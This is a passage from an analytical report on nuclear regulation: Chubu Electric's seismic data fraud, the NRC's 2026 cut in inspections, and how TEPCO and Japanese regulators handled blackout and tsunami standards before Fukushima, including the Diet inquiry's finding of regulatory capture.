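The NRA learned of this from a whistleblower, not from the calculations. The whistleblower reported it through a legal reporting system in February 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric’s Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* (2026), and the NRA questioned Chubu repeatedly from May. By then it had been reviewing the plant for about ten years. Chubu's admission came in December 2025, according to The Japan News' *Japan’s nuclear watchdog starts probe of plant operator’s HQ over data fraud* (2026). The company told the public on 5 January 2026, 11 months after the tip.

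The NRA then acted quickly:

- On 7 January it suspended the review. Its chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called the data a fabrication and said he expected the review to start again from the beginning.
- On 26 January its inspectors entered Chubu's headquarters in Nagoya to examine records and interview employees.
- It gave the company until 31 March to report the facts.
- On 1 July its officials announced that the misconduct had continued even after the investigation began, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

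Chubu had also overwritten data. Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up and, according to Nuclear Engineering International, felt "there was malicious intent". He ordered officials to find out, before the NRA decided on a penalty, whether executives were involved. The company apologised.

The regulator learned of the fraud before it had approved a restart and, as an independent agency with legal powers, was able to halt the process immediately. But detection depended on one insider coming forward. NRA reviewers could study the chosen wave for years without learning how Chubu had picked it. To check the selection, they would have needed all the waves Chubu had generated, including those it rejected, or the means to repeat the simulation themselves. At Davis-Besse, the equivalent check would have been to watch the videos of past inspections before accepting FirstEnergy's description of them.

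### The 2026 cut in inspections

On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved the largest change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. That change, the steps the agency took in 2025 and a separate proposal on security would together reduce baseline inspections by 38%. The table gives King's estimates of annual hours at a typical site with two reactors.

| Area | Before | Proposed |
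|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Indicators, problem-solving and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

King wrote that inspection hours had fallen only about 7% since 2000, while the industry had improved much more. Crowell called the comparison somewhat misleading, because hours had risen to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 before falling. The proposed total is 48% below that peak.

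The commissioners made the change partly because Congress had told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act to make its inspections more efficient, and the President had told it in Executive Order 14300 to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* also argues that some inspections took many hours but produced few findings or safety benefits. King's staff acknowledged that without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors might miss some hidden faults and might be slower to notice the causes of declining performance.

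The final decision cuts engineering inspections further than the staff had proposed. King had proposed replacing them with a smaller inspection of 175 hours every year. The commissioners' instructions, in Herrera's *Staff Requirements* (2026), require it only every three years. That removes another 117 hours a year on average, which by itself would bring the total cut to about 44%. Crowell and Marzano had argued for keeping a yearly inspection. Marzano pointed out that engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so a long list of minor findings may mean that they are doing their job. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, the chairman, Ho Nieh, came up with the longer interval and thought other inspections could cover the same work.

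However, the commissioners kept a team inspection that King had wanted to abolish. The team checks whether an operator finds and fixes its own problems. It will visit every three years instead of every two, with two fewer members, which restores some of the hours.

The NRC will keep at least two resident inspectors at each site. These NRC employees work at the plant every day, walking through it, watching the control room and reading the operator's list of problems. The agency limits how long they can stay at one plant, partly so that they do not come to see themselves as part of its staff. Keeping them is the strongest safeguard in the new programme because they give the NRC facts that do not pass through the operator's reports.

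They will also have more to do. King expected them to help with engineering, security and emergency inspections that specialists from the regional offices used to carry out. Marzano worried about overloading them, and Crowell doubted that short courses could replace specialist experience. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reported that seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, though that was an improvement on earlier years.

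The NRC is giving operators more responsibility for security drills. It now runs exercises in which a mock force attacks the plant, but it will phase these out by 2028. Operators will then run the drills and the NRC will observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

### The safety record behind the cut

The case for fewer inspections depends on the industry's good record, and operators supply part of that record themselves. How serious this objection is depends on which of King's four main measures one considers:

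| Measure | Change King reported | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Events that could have led to core damage | Down about 60% over 25 years | NRC analysis, largely of operators' event reports |
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | About half as many per year since 2020 as in 2000–2004 | Operators' reports |
| Findings worse than green | Down about 70% since 2015, compared with 2000–2014 | NRC inspectors |
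| Indicators worse than green | Down 86% over the same periods | Operators' reports |

Shutdowns are hard to hide because the plant stops sending power to the grid and the resident inspectors would notice. Half as many now occur, which is good evidence of real improvement despite a slight rise in the latest figures. Operators have also modified plants to make accidents less likely. The objection is strongest for the indicators, and the same decision ended the separate inspection procedure for verifying them. King reasonably defended that step on the grounds that inspectors had found very few errors in 25 years, and hardly any would have changed a plant's rating. Inspectors can still check the indicators during other work.

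Inspectors' findings have a different weakness, because their number depends partly on how much inspectors inspect. Green findings fell to their lowest point in 2020, when the pandemic restricted inspectors' visits, and rose again as normal inspections resumed. King himself attributed the dip to the restrictions. His staff relied less on green findings than on the measures in the table, because revised guidance and changing interpretations had affected how many problems inspectors recorded. Still, inspectors who spend 38% less time at plants could report fewer problems, making the new programme look successful even if the plants are no safer than before.

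Changes in the NRC's definitions will add to the difficulty. Inspectors used to document some problems that had reduced a plant's safety margin without disabling any equipment. Under the new criteria they will generally treat these as minor and leave them out of the count of findings. The operator still has to correct them, but Crowell noted that an unknown share will now appear only in the operator's own records. The commissioners had also decided in January 2026 that white findings would no longer affect a plant's rating if the operator identified the problem itself. That gives operators a worthwhile incentive to look for problems and admit them, but it makes ratings from before and after 2026 not comparable.

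When NRC staff proposed an earlier round of cuts in 2019, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists disputed that good performance justified them, Courthouse News reported. Inspections may be one reason for the good performance. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). In September 2026, a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had adequately assessed the combined effect of all its reforms on safety and independent oversight.

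The NRC plans to assess the new programme by December 2028 and can restore inspections if safety declines significantly. Counts of findings and green ratings will be poor evidence for that assessment, because the agency has changed how it produces both. A better test would be for inspectors from outside a plant to review the problems its operator has recorded as minor and judge how many they would have classed as more serious. Crowell asked for a review along these lines, and Marzano wanted the NRC to publish how operators resolve the problems that inspectors point out.

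## How Japanese operators shaped the blackout and tsunami standards

Before 2011, Japanese operators also supplied the content of safety standards, but the process left a much thinner public record than the NRC's endorsements of NEI guidance. Most of the details emerged after the Fukushima accident, in three sets of reports that disagree in places. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, created by the Diet, Japan's parliament, published its report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, in July 2012. A separate government-appointed inquiry covered the standards in a chapter of its interim report, *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項* (2011), and a chapter of its final report, translated as *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents and Expansion* (2012). TEPCO defended itself in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012), which critics called a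 self-justification, and was more critical of itself nine months later in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013).

### The 1992 request for a "composition"

In 1990 the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) endorsed a guideline that let plant designers disregard station blackouts of 30 minutes or longer. Other countries had begun to require preparations for long blackouts, and in 1991 the NSC set up a working group to consider changing the guideline. According to an editorial in The Japan Times, the group consisted of five experts and officials from TEPCO, Kansai Electric and the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, which worked closely with the utilities.

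In October 1992 the NSC's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why the guideline need not cover blackouts longer than 30 minutes. According to The Japan Times, TEPCO replied that plants would be safe enough if operators controlled them properly, and pointed to the reliability of emergency power supplies. Kansai Electric called the risk extremely low. TEPCO's text went into the working group's report, and the NSC added no measures against long blackouts. The newspaper dates the report to 1992 and the Diet inquiry dates the NSC's position to 1993, but both say that operators wrote the reasons for it. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC when the document came to light, apologised and said it had been inappropriate to involve power companies in the draft.

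An argument from reliability holds only if emergency supplies fail independently of one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant has two diesel generators and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts. But if a single flood would disable both, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of that flood, however well they are maintained. TEPCO admitted in 2013 that it had not given enough thought to earthquakes and tsunamis as common causes of failure, either when it designed Fukushima Daiichi or afterwards.

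On 11 March 2011 the earthquake cut all power from the grid to Fukushima Daiichi. A faulty cable prevented TEPCO from using a backup line from another utility. The tsunami then flooded generators, switchgear and the pumps that supplied cooling seawater. Only one emergency generator at the six reactors kept working, an air-cooled one at Unit 6. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost battery power, and Unit 3's batteries ran out early on 13 March.

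A somewhat stricter guideline might not have prevented the meltdowns. TEPCO's accident procedures already used figures such as eight hours for the length of blackout the plant could endure, and this one lasted for days. A requirement for equipment that the same flood could not reach would have helped much more. The Diet inquiry identified a later opportunity to introduce one. NISA learned of the measures against large fires and explosions that the NRC had required after the attacks of September 2001, but did not pass them on. The inquiry thought the accident might have been preventable if NISA had told operators the less sensitive details and required them to act. The NRC had kept the measures secret because they concerned terrorism, which partly explains NISA's silence. TEPCO said that one of its own mistakes was failing to gather such information from abroad.

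### A tsunami method from the utilities' research

TEPCO applied for Fukushima Daiichi's licences between 1966 and 1972, when computer simulation of tsunamis was not yet common. It based the design on the highest water level that the 1960 Chilean tsunami had reached at the nearby port of Onahama, 3.122 metres above the port's reference level. (All heights below use the same reference level.) TEPCO placed the emergency seawater pumps on ground at 4 metres and the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 on ground at 10 metres.

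After a tsunami devastated the island of Okushiri in 1993, government departments issued new guidance on coastal planning. Planners were to prepare for either the largest well-documented tsunami in history or the one that the largest earthquake conceivable on current knowledge would cause, whichever was higher. The utilities then jointly researched a method for nuclear plants. In 1999 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE), a professional society, set up a subcommittee to turn this and other research into a standard method. The government's inquiry found that no regulator had asked for this work, which was part of the industry's own research.

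The subcommittee's chairman, Nobuo Shuto, was a professor at Iwate Prefectural University. Its other members included academics, utility staff and researchers from the Central Research Institute of Electric Power Industry, the utilities' research body. That institute, TEPCO and others also formed the secretariat, which prepared the papers for each meeting, so industry employees largely controlled the material the academics saw. The industry had also paid for the research that the subcommittee started from.

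The result was JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002). An operator using it would take these steps:

1. It searches historical records for the tsunamis that probably affected its site most, and checks the evidence of how high the water rose.
2. It builds a model of the earthquake fault behind each tsunami and adjusts the model until a simulation reproduces those heights.
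3. From the best model, it sets up a standard fault for the size of earthquake it has to assume in that area.
4. It varies the fault's position, angle and other features within reasonable limits, runs many simulations and picks the worst result for the site.
5. It adds the tide to get the design water level.

The fourth step makes the result more cautious than assuming that past tsunamis will recur unchanged. But the first step limits the calculation to tsunamis with reasonably reliable records of water heights, which in practice meant those of the last few hundred years. If a larger tsunami had struck earlier and left no such record, the operator would not consider it. The government's inquiry pointed out that the published method contained no warning about this limitation.

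### A safety factor of 1.0

The subcommittee also had to decide whether to multiply the calculated height by a correction factor, as engineers often do to allow for uncertainty. In November 2000 the secretariat proposed a factor of 1.0, which would leave the height unchanged. It argued that the method already gave heights that averaged about twice those of past tsunamis and exceeded the recorded heights in about 98% of cases. When someone asked about waves larger than the calculated one, the secretariat agreed that operators should eventually plan for them, but asked members to consider only whether 1.0 was reasonable. Shuto accepted 1.0 for the time being and wanted to leave room for a later revision. Fumihiko Imamura, a tsunami researcher on the subcommittee, told the government's inquiry that members had not discussed the factor in depth because it came up at the very end.

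The choice of which earthquakes to consider mattered more than the safety factor, which has attracted a lot of attention since the accident. A modestly higher factor would not have kept the reactor buildings dry. TEPCO's highest result for Fukushima Daiichi in 2002 was 5.7 metres. A factor of 1.5 would have raised that to about 8.6 metres and forced TEPCO to protect its seawater pumps much better, but the calculated wave would have reached the ground on which the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood only with a factor of about 1.75.

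In July 2000, Shuto had asked whether the method was supposed to guarantee that important equipment would not flood, or whether operators should accept that a larger wave might come and plan for it. The secretariat chose the guarantee. It said that nuclear plants must never release radioactivity, so it would be difficult to adopt an approach that allowed for a wave larger than the plant was designed for. A member of the secretariat later told the government's inquiry that it had also considered cost, since operators would have been spending money to prepare for something they did not expect to happen.

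In March 2000 the utilities' federation gave the subcommittee a paper explaining that reactors needed the seawater pumps to remove heat after shutdown, and that a tsunami could submerge the pumps' motors.

### How the method became the standard

NISA asked for an explanation of the method shortly before JSCE published it. On 29 January 2002, TEPCO and other companies on the secretariat described the result as the largest tsunami to assume for construction, and said that a larger one could not be absolutely ruled out scientifically. In March, TEPCO applied the method to Fukushima Daiichi and estimated a tsunami height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres. It raised the motors of the seawater pumps serving Unit 6's emergency generators so that their lower ends stood at 5.8 metres, 10 centimetres above the highest estimate. The utilities reported their results to NISA, which gave no particular instructions.

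No Japanese regulator issued anything like an American regulatory guide for the method. In 2003 a working group helping the NSC revise its earthquake guide asked how safety reviewers could adopt a method written by a private body. The NSC's staff replied that people who had worked on the government's 1997 coastal guidance had helped write the method, and that reviewers could probably use it because no textbook method existed. They expected the Japan Electric Association to include it in its own guidelines later, after public comment. According to JSCE, the association published guidelines based on the method in 2008. Operators had by then been using it for six years, and a TEPCO manager, Toshiaki Sakai, had presented it at an international workshop in a talk entitled *Tsunami Evaluation Method for Nuclear Power Stations in Japan* (2007).

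NSC staff who handled the method told the government's inquiry that they had simply thought it was good because it gave waves about twice as high as past ones, which was the secretariat's own argument. The NSC did not check the method with a confirmatory analysis or attach conditions, though NRC staff often do so when they endorse an NEI document.

### The official earthquake forecast

In July 2002, five months after JSCE published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. JSCE's method had assumed that no such earthquake would occur there.

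The utilities were not alone in doubting the forecast. Many seismologists thought that earthquakes repeat past patterns, so a stretch of the trench with no history of large ones would probably stay quiet. Kunihiko Shimazaki disagreed, arguing that the historical record was too short to support that conclusion. In 2006 the government's Central Disaster Management Council left the Fukushima scenario out of its plans, saying that it needed firmer evidence before placing legal duties on local authorities. But a council planning for whole coastlines may reasonably accept more risk than the owner of a nuclear plant.

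The JSCE subcommittee moved the question into a research project on the probability of tsunamis. It gave earthquake specialists' opinions four times the weight of other respondents' and considered the method a prototype. Using this research, TEPCO estimated the chance of a wave above its design height at roughly 1 in 10,000 per year, and did not consider the resulting risk large. That judgment is hard to defend, because if even half of such waves would have damaged the core, tsunamis alone would have added about 5 in 100,000 per year to the core damage frequency. This is at least as much as the usual total from all causes at an American plant.

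The Diet inquiry found that NISA and TEPCO both knew by 2006 that a tsunami above the JSCE estimate could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core, and that one above the plant's ground level could cut off all power. It also found that NISA knew TEPCO was putting off its response but gave no clear instruction. TEPCO played down the 2006 study. It said that its engineers and NISA's had assumed a wave one metre above ground level that continued indefinitely, so it was no surprise that water entered the buildings, and that they had not considered how likely such a wave was. TEPCO was right that the study did not predict a tsunami, but the study did show how badly one could damage the plant.

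### TEPCO's 2008 estimate

In 2008 TEPCO calculated how high the tsunami would be if an earthquake like the one that caused the Sanriku tsunami of 1896 struck off Fukushima. The result was far above the design height. Later that year TEPCO tried a model of the Jogan tsunami of 869, which researchers were reconstructing from sand deposits. The table compares these figures with the water height in 2011.

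| Basis of the figure | Height at Fukushima Daiichi (metres) |
|---|---|
| Original licences, from the 1960 tsunami | 3.1 |
| JSCE method, March 2002 | 5.4–5.7 |
| Jogan model, using a research paper from December 2008 | about 7.8–8.9 at the seawater intakes |
| Sanriku model moved south, 2008 | 8.4–10.2 at the intakes; up to 15.7 on land south of Units 1–4 |
| Flooding around Units 1–4, 11 March 2011 | about 11.5–15.5 |

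In its 2012 report, TEPCO called the 2008 figures hypothetical and unrealistic. It said it had asked JSCE to develop a model of a tsunami source off Fukushima because nobody had established one. TEPCO also argued that no Japanese earthquake institute had expected several sections of the fault to break together in a magnitude 9 earthquake.

Testimony and documents from later court cases give a different account of TEPCO's own engineers. Okuyama, in *TEPCO and its governance*, reports that the company's civil engineering group decided around December 2007 to adopt the official forecast because the plant would have to comply with new earthquake rules. After receiving the 15.7-metre estimate, the group began to study a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July 2008, Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask JSCE for more research and keep the old design height in the meantime.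 Makoto Takao, who managed the engineering group, testified that he "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected JSCE to confirm that TEPCO needed some kind of protection. Sakai, who had presented the JSCE method abroad the year before, saw the decision as "buying time".

Some of Muto's colleagues did doubt the estimate. Kazuhiko Yamashita, a senior manager, told prosecutors that he was uncomfortable with it and thought it unrealistic to build defences for such a wave. In 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence, and the testimony does not prove that they expected a disaster. But it undermines the impression TEPCO's 2012 report gave that the figures were only a trial calculation, because the engineers responsible for tsunami safety had wanted to act on them. In 2009 the engineers proposed a team from several departments to work on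 countermeasures, and TEPCO rejected that too.

TEPCO's estimate of 15.7 metres was close to the flooding in 2011 partly by coincidence. The company had modelled a smaller earthquake in a different place, and its highest figure was for the south side of the site. A wall designed for the modelled wave might not have kept out the real one. But the estimate was high enough to justify moving emergency generators or making rooms watertight, which would have helped against a wave from any direction.

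TEPCO had sent the question back to JSCE, whose tsunami subcommittee depended on TEPCO staff for some of its work. While JSCE studied it, the design height from the original method remained in use. On 3 March 2011, eight days before the accident, TEPCO also asked the education ministry to make a new draft of the official forecast less definite about the source of the Jogan earthquake and whether such earthquakes recurred. According to the final report of the government's inquiry, the ministry agreed to consider clearer wording but refused to change the science. The version published that November did not include the changes TEPCO had requested.

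### Severe accidents as a voluntary matter

In May 1992 the NSC encouraged operators to draw up measures against severe accidents but did not legally require them. TEPCO did so between 1994 and 2002. It added ways to get water into a reactor, for example through firefighting pipes, and wrote procedures for using them. These measures dealt only with internal events, meaning failures that start inside the plant, such as a broken pipe.

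TEPCO explained that in 1992 engineers had no established way to assess the risk from external events such as earthquakes, and that tsunami risk was even harder to assess. The government's inquiry agreed that this was true of Japanese practice at the time, although the NRC had already published detailed studies of earthquakes and fires at two American plants in 1990. The explanation is weaker for later years, because a Japanese government agency described earthquake risk methods as approaching maturity in 2005, and the Atomic Energy Society of Japan published a standard for them in 2007. TEPCO said it had worked on external risks without any official prompting, which can be true even though the inquiry found that it had never considered severe accident measures for earthquakes stronger than its plants were designed to withstand.

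NISA came to know less about operators' risk assessments after a reform meant to strengthen regulation. In 2002 TEPCO admitted falsifying inspection records. NISA responded in October 2003 by legally requiring the safety review that operators carried out every ten years. But the risk assessments within the review stayed voluntary, and NISA stopped collecting them and having experts evaluate them. Its inspectors instead checked that operators had planned and carried out a review. A NISA official told the inquiry he had known that the agency would no longer see the assessments directly, but thought supervising the operators' quality systems would be more effective. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the committee on the reform, said officials were preoccupied with checking old records after the scandal.

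The NSC had another chance to reconsider when outside experts reviewed the severe accident plans for a new reactor at the Tomari plant in Hokkaido. In January 2009 the experts recommended that future plans cover large earthquakes and that regulators reconsider whether such measures should remain voluntary. The inquiry found no sign that the NSC followed this up. Its chairman at the time, Atsuyuki Suzuki, said that no more new reactors were then planned and that the NSC was busy with earthquake checks on existing ones. He also said that operators found it hard to change a design after promising it to local people.

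Almost all of TEPCO's severe accident equipment failed in March 2011 because it relied on the plant's power supplies, which had flooded. The Diet inquiry reported that workers who tried to release pressure from the reactors had to study incomplete diagrams by torchlight. It blamed the company's lack of preparation more than the workers' decisions.

### The 2006 seismic guide

The NSC finished revising its earthquake design guide in September 2006, after more than five years of work. The revised guide was the first Japanese nuclear guide to require designers to consider tsunamis in every case. But it covered them in only one sentence, which required safety functions to survive any tsunami that designers could reasonably expect during the plant's life, even an extremely rare one.

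The NSC did not define "extremely rare" or specify how to calculate a wave's height. Some of those involved thought the phrase covered any earthquake on a fault that had moved in the last 120,000 to 130,000 years, but JSCE's simulations used records going back only a few centuries. The drafting committee had several seismologists, including critics of the government, but no tsunami specialist. In 2003 a member of its working group suggested that the NSC write a separate tsunami guide if the problem was important. The group's leader postponed the discussion, and the group never returned to it. The utilities' method therefore remained the practical way to meet the requirement.

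NISA told operators to check their existing plants against the new guide. TEPCO promised a final report by June 2009 but, according to the Diet inquiry, later postponed it internally to January 2016. The inquiry found that NISA treated the checks as voluntary and tacitly accepted the delay. It also found that NISA and TEPCO both knew the plant needed strengthening, but that TEPCO had done none of this work on Units 1 to 3.

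TEPCO attributed the delay to extra investigations that the government ordered after an earthquake in 2007 damaged another of the company's plants. Surveys at sea needed special ships, and all the utilities were competing for the same analysts. In December 2008 TEPCO withdrew its deadline without setting a new one. By December 2010 it had an internal plan to finish between the financial years 2011 and 2015. Japan's 2015 financial year ended in March 2016, so TEPCO's dates are consistent with the Diet inquiry's. TEPCO also listed improvements it had made at its Fukushima plants, such as stronger ground beneath emergency routes, but these do not contradict the inquiry's point about the reactors themselves.

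Nobody has established how much the missing work mattered. TEPCO said that, as far as it could confirm, the earthquake had damaged hardly any important safety equipment. It calculated that the strain on the reactor building's walls at Unit 2, which had the strongest recorded shaking, was less than a quarter of the limit. The government's inquiry cautioned that this was only an estimate because investigators could not inspect much of the plant. The Diet inquiry said that the earthquake might have caused a small leak of cooling water in Unit 1.

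The delay had a clearer effect on tsunami safety. TEPCO had submitted interim reports on earthquake shaking, and NISA accepted its figures in July 2009. But TEPCO had left tsunamis for the final report, which NISA was still waiting for when the tsunami struck in March 2011.

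## The Japanese parliamentary inquiry's finding of regulatory capture

The Diet inquiry concluded that these delays all occurred because TEPCO had gained more power than the agencies responsible for regulating it. The evidence for this is strong on severe accident measures but weaker on tsunamis, where NISA had its own reasons for doing little.

### An inquiry with parliamentary powers

Japan's parliament had never created an independent commission of inquiry. It passed a law to establish this one in September 2011, and in December the presiding officers of its two houses appointed ten members, who had about six months to report. Kurokawa was a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The other members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor, a science journalist and a business leader from Okuma, one of the towns where the plant is located.

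The Diet inquiry had the legal power to demand documents and used it for 13 items. If a witness refused to cooperate, its members could ask a joint council of both houses to use parliament's own investigative powers, but they never did, because everyone they needed agreed to help. They interviewed 1,167 people, counting repeat interviews separately, for a total of more than 900 hours, and sent TEPCO, the regulators and others more than 2,000 requests for material. They questioned 38 witnesses at 19 public meetings and streamed all but the first meeting online.

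The inquiry's reliance on cooperation carried risks. Its members wanted to inspect equipment on the fourth floor of the Unit 1 reactor building, where they suspected earthquake damage. In February 2013 the Asahi Shimbun reported that a TEPCO manager had obstructed the visit by falsely telling them that a new cover had left the building dark. TEPCO asked three lawyers to examine the allegation, and they reported to its president that March.

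### A reversed relationship

The inquiry's members traced the root cause of the accident to the relationship between TEPCO and successive regulators. They wrote that the regulator and the regulated had reversed roles, and that the monitoring and supervision of nuclear safety had collapsed as a result. In a footnote in both the full report and its Japanese digest, they added that regulatory capture could also explain this, and defined it as a regulator becoming the industry's captive and devoting itself to maximising the industry's profits.

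Part 5 of the report, on the organisations involved, is blunter, and one of its headings calls the regulators captives of TEPCO and the utilities' federation. According to its summary, the regulators accepted the federation's proposals wholesale and lacked the ability to overcome the industry's resistance.

But Part 5 also describes something closer to a bargain. Regulators and operators both started from the premise that existing reactors would keep running, then looked for a compromise that would appear respectable. If their roles had simply been reversed, the regulator might have acted had the operator not overruled it. In a bargain, the regulator had its own interest to protect, and would still have had it after cutting its ties to the industry.

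### Links in the argument

NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the inquiry inferred that TEPCO got its power over NISA from its close relationship with that ministry. One of the clearest examples of the ministry's influence began in 2006, when the NSC started to consider adopting international standards for protecting residents during an accident, including by evacuation. NISA feared that this would alarm residents and disrupt a plan to burn recycled plutonium fuel in ordinary reactors. The NSC could not explain convincingly how residents would benefit, and it effectively shelved the idea. But NISA was protecting a government policy, so the episode is better evidence against housing a regulator in such a ministry than it is of an operator's control.

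The inquiry also found that the regulators had less expertise than the operators. Japanese ministries move officials to a new post every few years, so NISA's staff had little time to master reactor technology. Officials who expected to return to the ministry also had reason not to obstruct its policies. How much rotation affected any particular decision can only be inferred. A lack of expertise could explain why NISA accepted the utilities' tsunami method in 2002 without examining it closely, but not why the agency did not act after 2006, when it knew what a large tsunami could do to Fukushima Daiichi.

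The evidence on lobbying is more direct. Around 2010, regulators began moving toward mandatory severe accident measures because other countries had them. The operators lobbied the regulators through the utilities' federation. The inquiry reported that the operators' recurring aims in these negotiations were to keep new measures from causing problems in lawsuits and from leading to backfitting that would reduce the running time of existing reactors.

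Because the measures were voluntary, the equipment for them did not have to be as reliable as a plant's required safety systems, even though it was meant to work after those systems had failed. The inquiry pointed out that this equipment was often less robust than the safety systems and so was likely to fail before them.

Finally, regulators and operators both feared that stricter standards would help residents who were suing to close plants. If a regulator approves a plant and later adopts a standard that the plant does not meet, those residents can argue that the plant was never safe enough. The operator could lose the use of its reactor, and the regulator would have to defend its original approval. Both would be better off if the new standard never appeared or did not apply to existing plants.

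The inquiry had good evidence that the operators had this fear. It also examined the risks that TEPCO discussed in meetings and recorded in its management tables. The company treated natural disasters as a threat to public trust and to its reactors' running time, and left the danger of a severe accident to its nuclear division. When researchers published new findings about tsunamis, TEPCO raised its estimate of the effect on its business, but not of the likelihood of a tsunami. The regulators' fear of lawsuits is harder to document, though it fits their conduct and would have given them a reason to delay new rules even without lobbying.

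### Capture or weakness?

The regulation of severe accident measures comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The operators lobbied in their own interest against binding rules, and still faced none in March 2011.

The effect of the lobbying is less clear. The measures had been voluntary since the early 1990s, and in 1991 an NSC panel had made a defensible case that regulations should not prescribe the details, because managing a severe accident depends on an operator's technical knowledge and ability to improvise. Regulators were only starting to reconsider two decades later. Binding rules might have come sooner without the industry's resistance, but nobody can say whether they would have been in force before the accident.

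The evidence on tsunamis suggests weakness more than capture. NISA told TEPCO orally to review its tsunami assumptions, and the instruction did not circulate within the company. NISA handled the whole review in private and kept no records, so pressure from TEPCO cannot be ruled out, but the lack of records is not evidence of it. NISA also lacked a legal framework for backfitting. Kurokawa and Ninomiya point out that regulators, ministries and the government had all failed to create one.

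After an earthquake struck a TEPCO plant in 2007, NISA tried to plan for a nuclear accident and a natural disaster happening together, even though it considered the combination extremely unlikely. Other government agencies and some local governments hosting plants objected to the burden, and NISA had still not found a way to proceed by 2011. A captured agency would have had little reason to propose such planning.

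The inquiry's own evidence therefore supports a narrower finding than a complete reversal. The industry used its superior knowledge to resist severe accident rules, and the regulators were too weak to overcome that resistance. But the regulators also wanted, independently of TEPCO, to defend their past approvals and the government's nuclear policy.

### The government's inquiry and the private commission

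The government's inquiry reported many of the same failures but recorded more ordinary explanations for them. Officials said they had been busy with other work or had trusted the utilities' tsunami method. These accounts are consistent with a weak and distracted regulator, but the officials' own conduct was in question, so they had reason to prefer an innocent explanation.

The two inquiries also disagreed about why emergency power was lost. The government's inquiry attributed the loss to flooding. The Diet inquiry objected that the tsunami arrival times usually cited came from a wave gauge 1.5 kilometres offshore, so at least one of Unit 1's generators might have failed before the water reached it. If the earthquake had done serious damage, the postponed strengthening work and NISA's tolerance of the delay would matter much more. However, the new Nuclear Regulation Authority concluded in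 2014 that the tsunami had caused the loss of power.

Accounts also differ on why Unit 1's operators shut off an emergency cooling system 11 minutes after it started. TEPCO and the government's inquiry said the operators did so to keep the reactor from cooling faster than its procedures allowed. But several of the workers involved told the Diet inquiry that pressure had been falling quickly and they wanted to check for a leak.

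A private commission organised by the journalist Yoichi Funabashi had reported in February 2012. It had no legal power to obtain evidence, and TEPCO's management declined to cooperate. Its explanation centred on the "safety myth", the belief that a serious accident could not happen in Japan. Operators and officials had reassured towns near the plants for decades, and preparing openly for a meltdown would have contradicted what they had said.

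The Diet inquiry described a similar belief, but thought it took hold as operators weakened the regulators. If the belief came first, the regulators could have neglected severe accidents without any lobbying. Both could be true, since a regulator that believes accidents are impossible will be easy to persuade that new rules are unnecessary. The myth was still a central concern in Suzuki's *Creating the "shape of this country"* (2026), which concluded a ten-year review of how Japan had applied the investigations' lessons. In the same review, Okuyama concluded that when lives are at stake, company managers should not ignore their engineers' technical judgment without a valid reason. TEPCO could have followed that advice in 2008 regardless of what NISA did.

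### "Made in Japan"

Many foreign readers learned of the inquiry's findings from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission's English summary, which had its own preface by Kurokawa. In it, he called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and traced its fundamental causes to Japanese culture, including "our reflexive obedience; our reluctance to question authority". He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have produced the same result.

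The preface to the Japanese report does not contain the phrase. In it, Kurokawa also criticised a national mindset, but tied it to particular institutions: nearly fifty years of one-party rule, and ministries and companies that hired new graduates together, promoted them by seniority and employed them for life. Under that system, he wrote, following precedent and defending the organisation became more important than protecting the public. According to a notice at the front of the English summary, the Japanese version prevails if the two differ.

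Critics of the English preface objected that blaming Japanese culture held nobody in particular responsible and allowed the executives and officials who had postponed safety measures to share the blame with the whole country. They also objected that it made the failure look peculiar to Japan, so regulators elsewhere might conclude that they had little to learn from it.

Kurokawa and Ninomiya answered the first objection in 2018. They wrote that the inquiry had avoided singling out individuals for blame because it wanted to show that new people in the same institutions could easily make the same mistakes. They pointed out that the report did criticise leaders of the government, NISA and TEPCO for their actions after the accident began. They also denied that culture is fixed, and described their criticism as a call for people to dissent.

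That is a good reason to examine institutions, but it does not require an appeal to national character. Reflexive obedience also poorly describes what happened inside TEPCO, where engineers pressed for tsunami defences and senior management turned them down.

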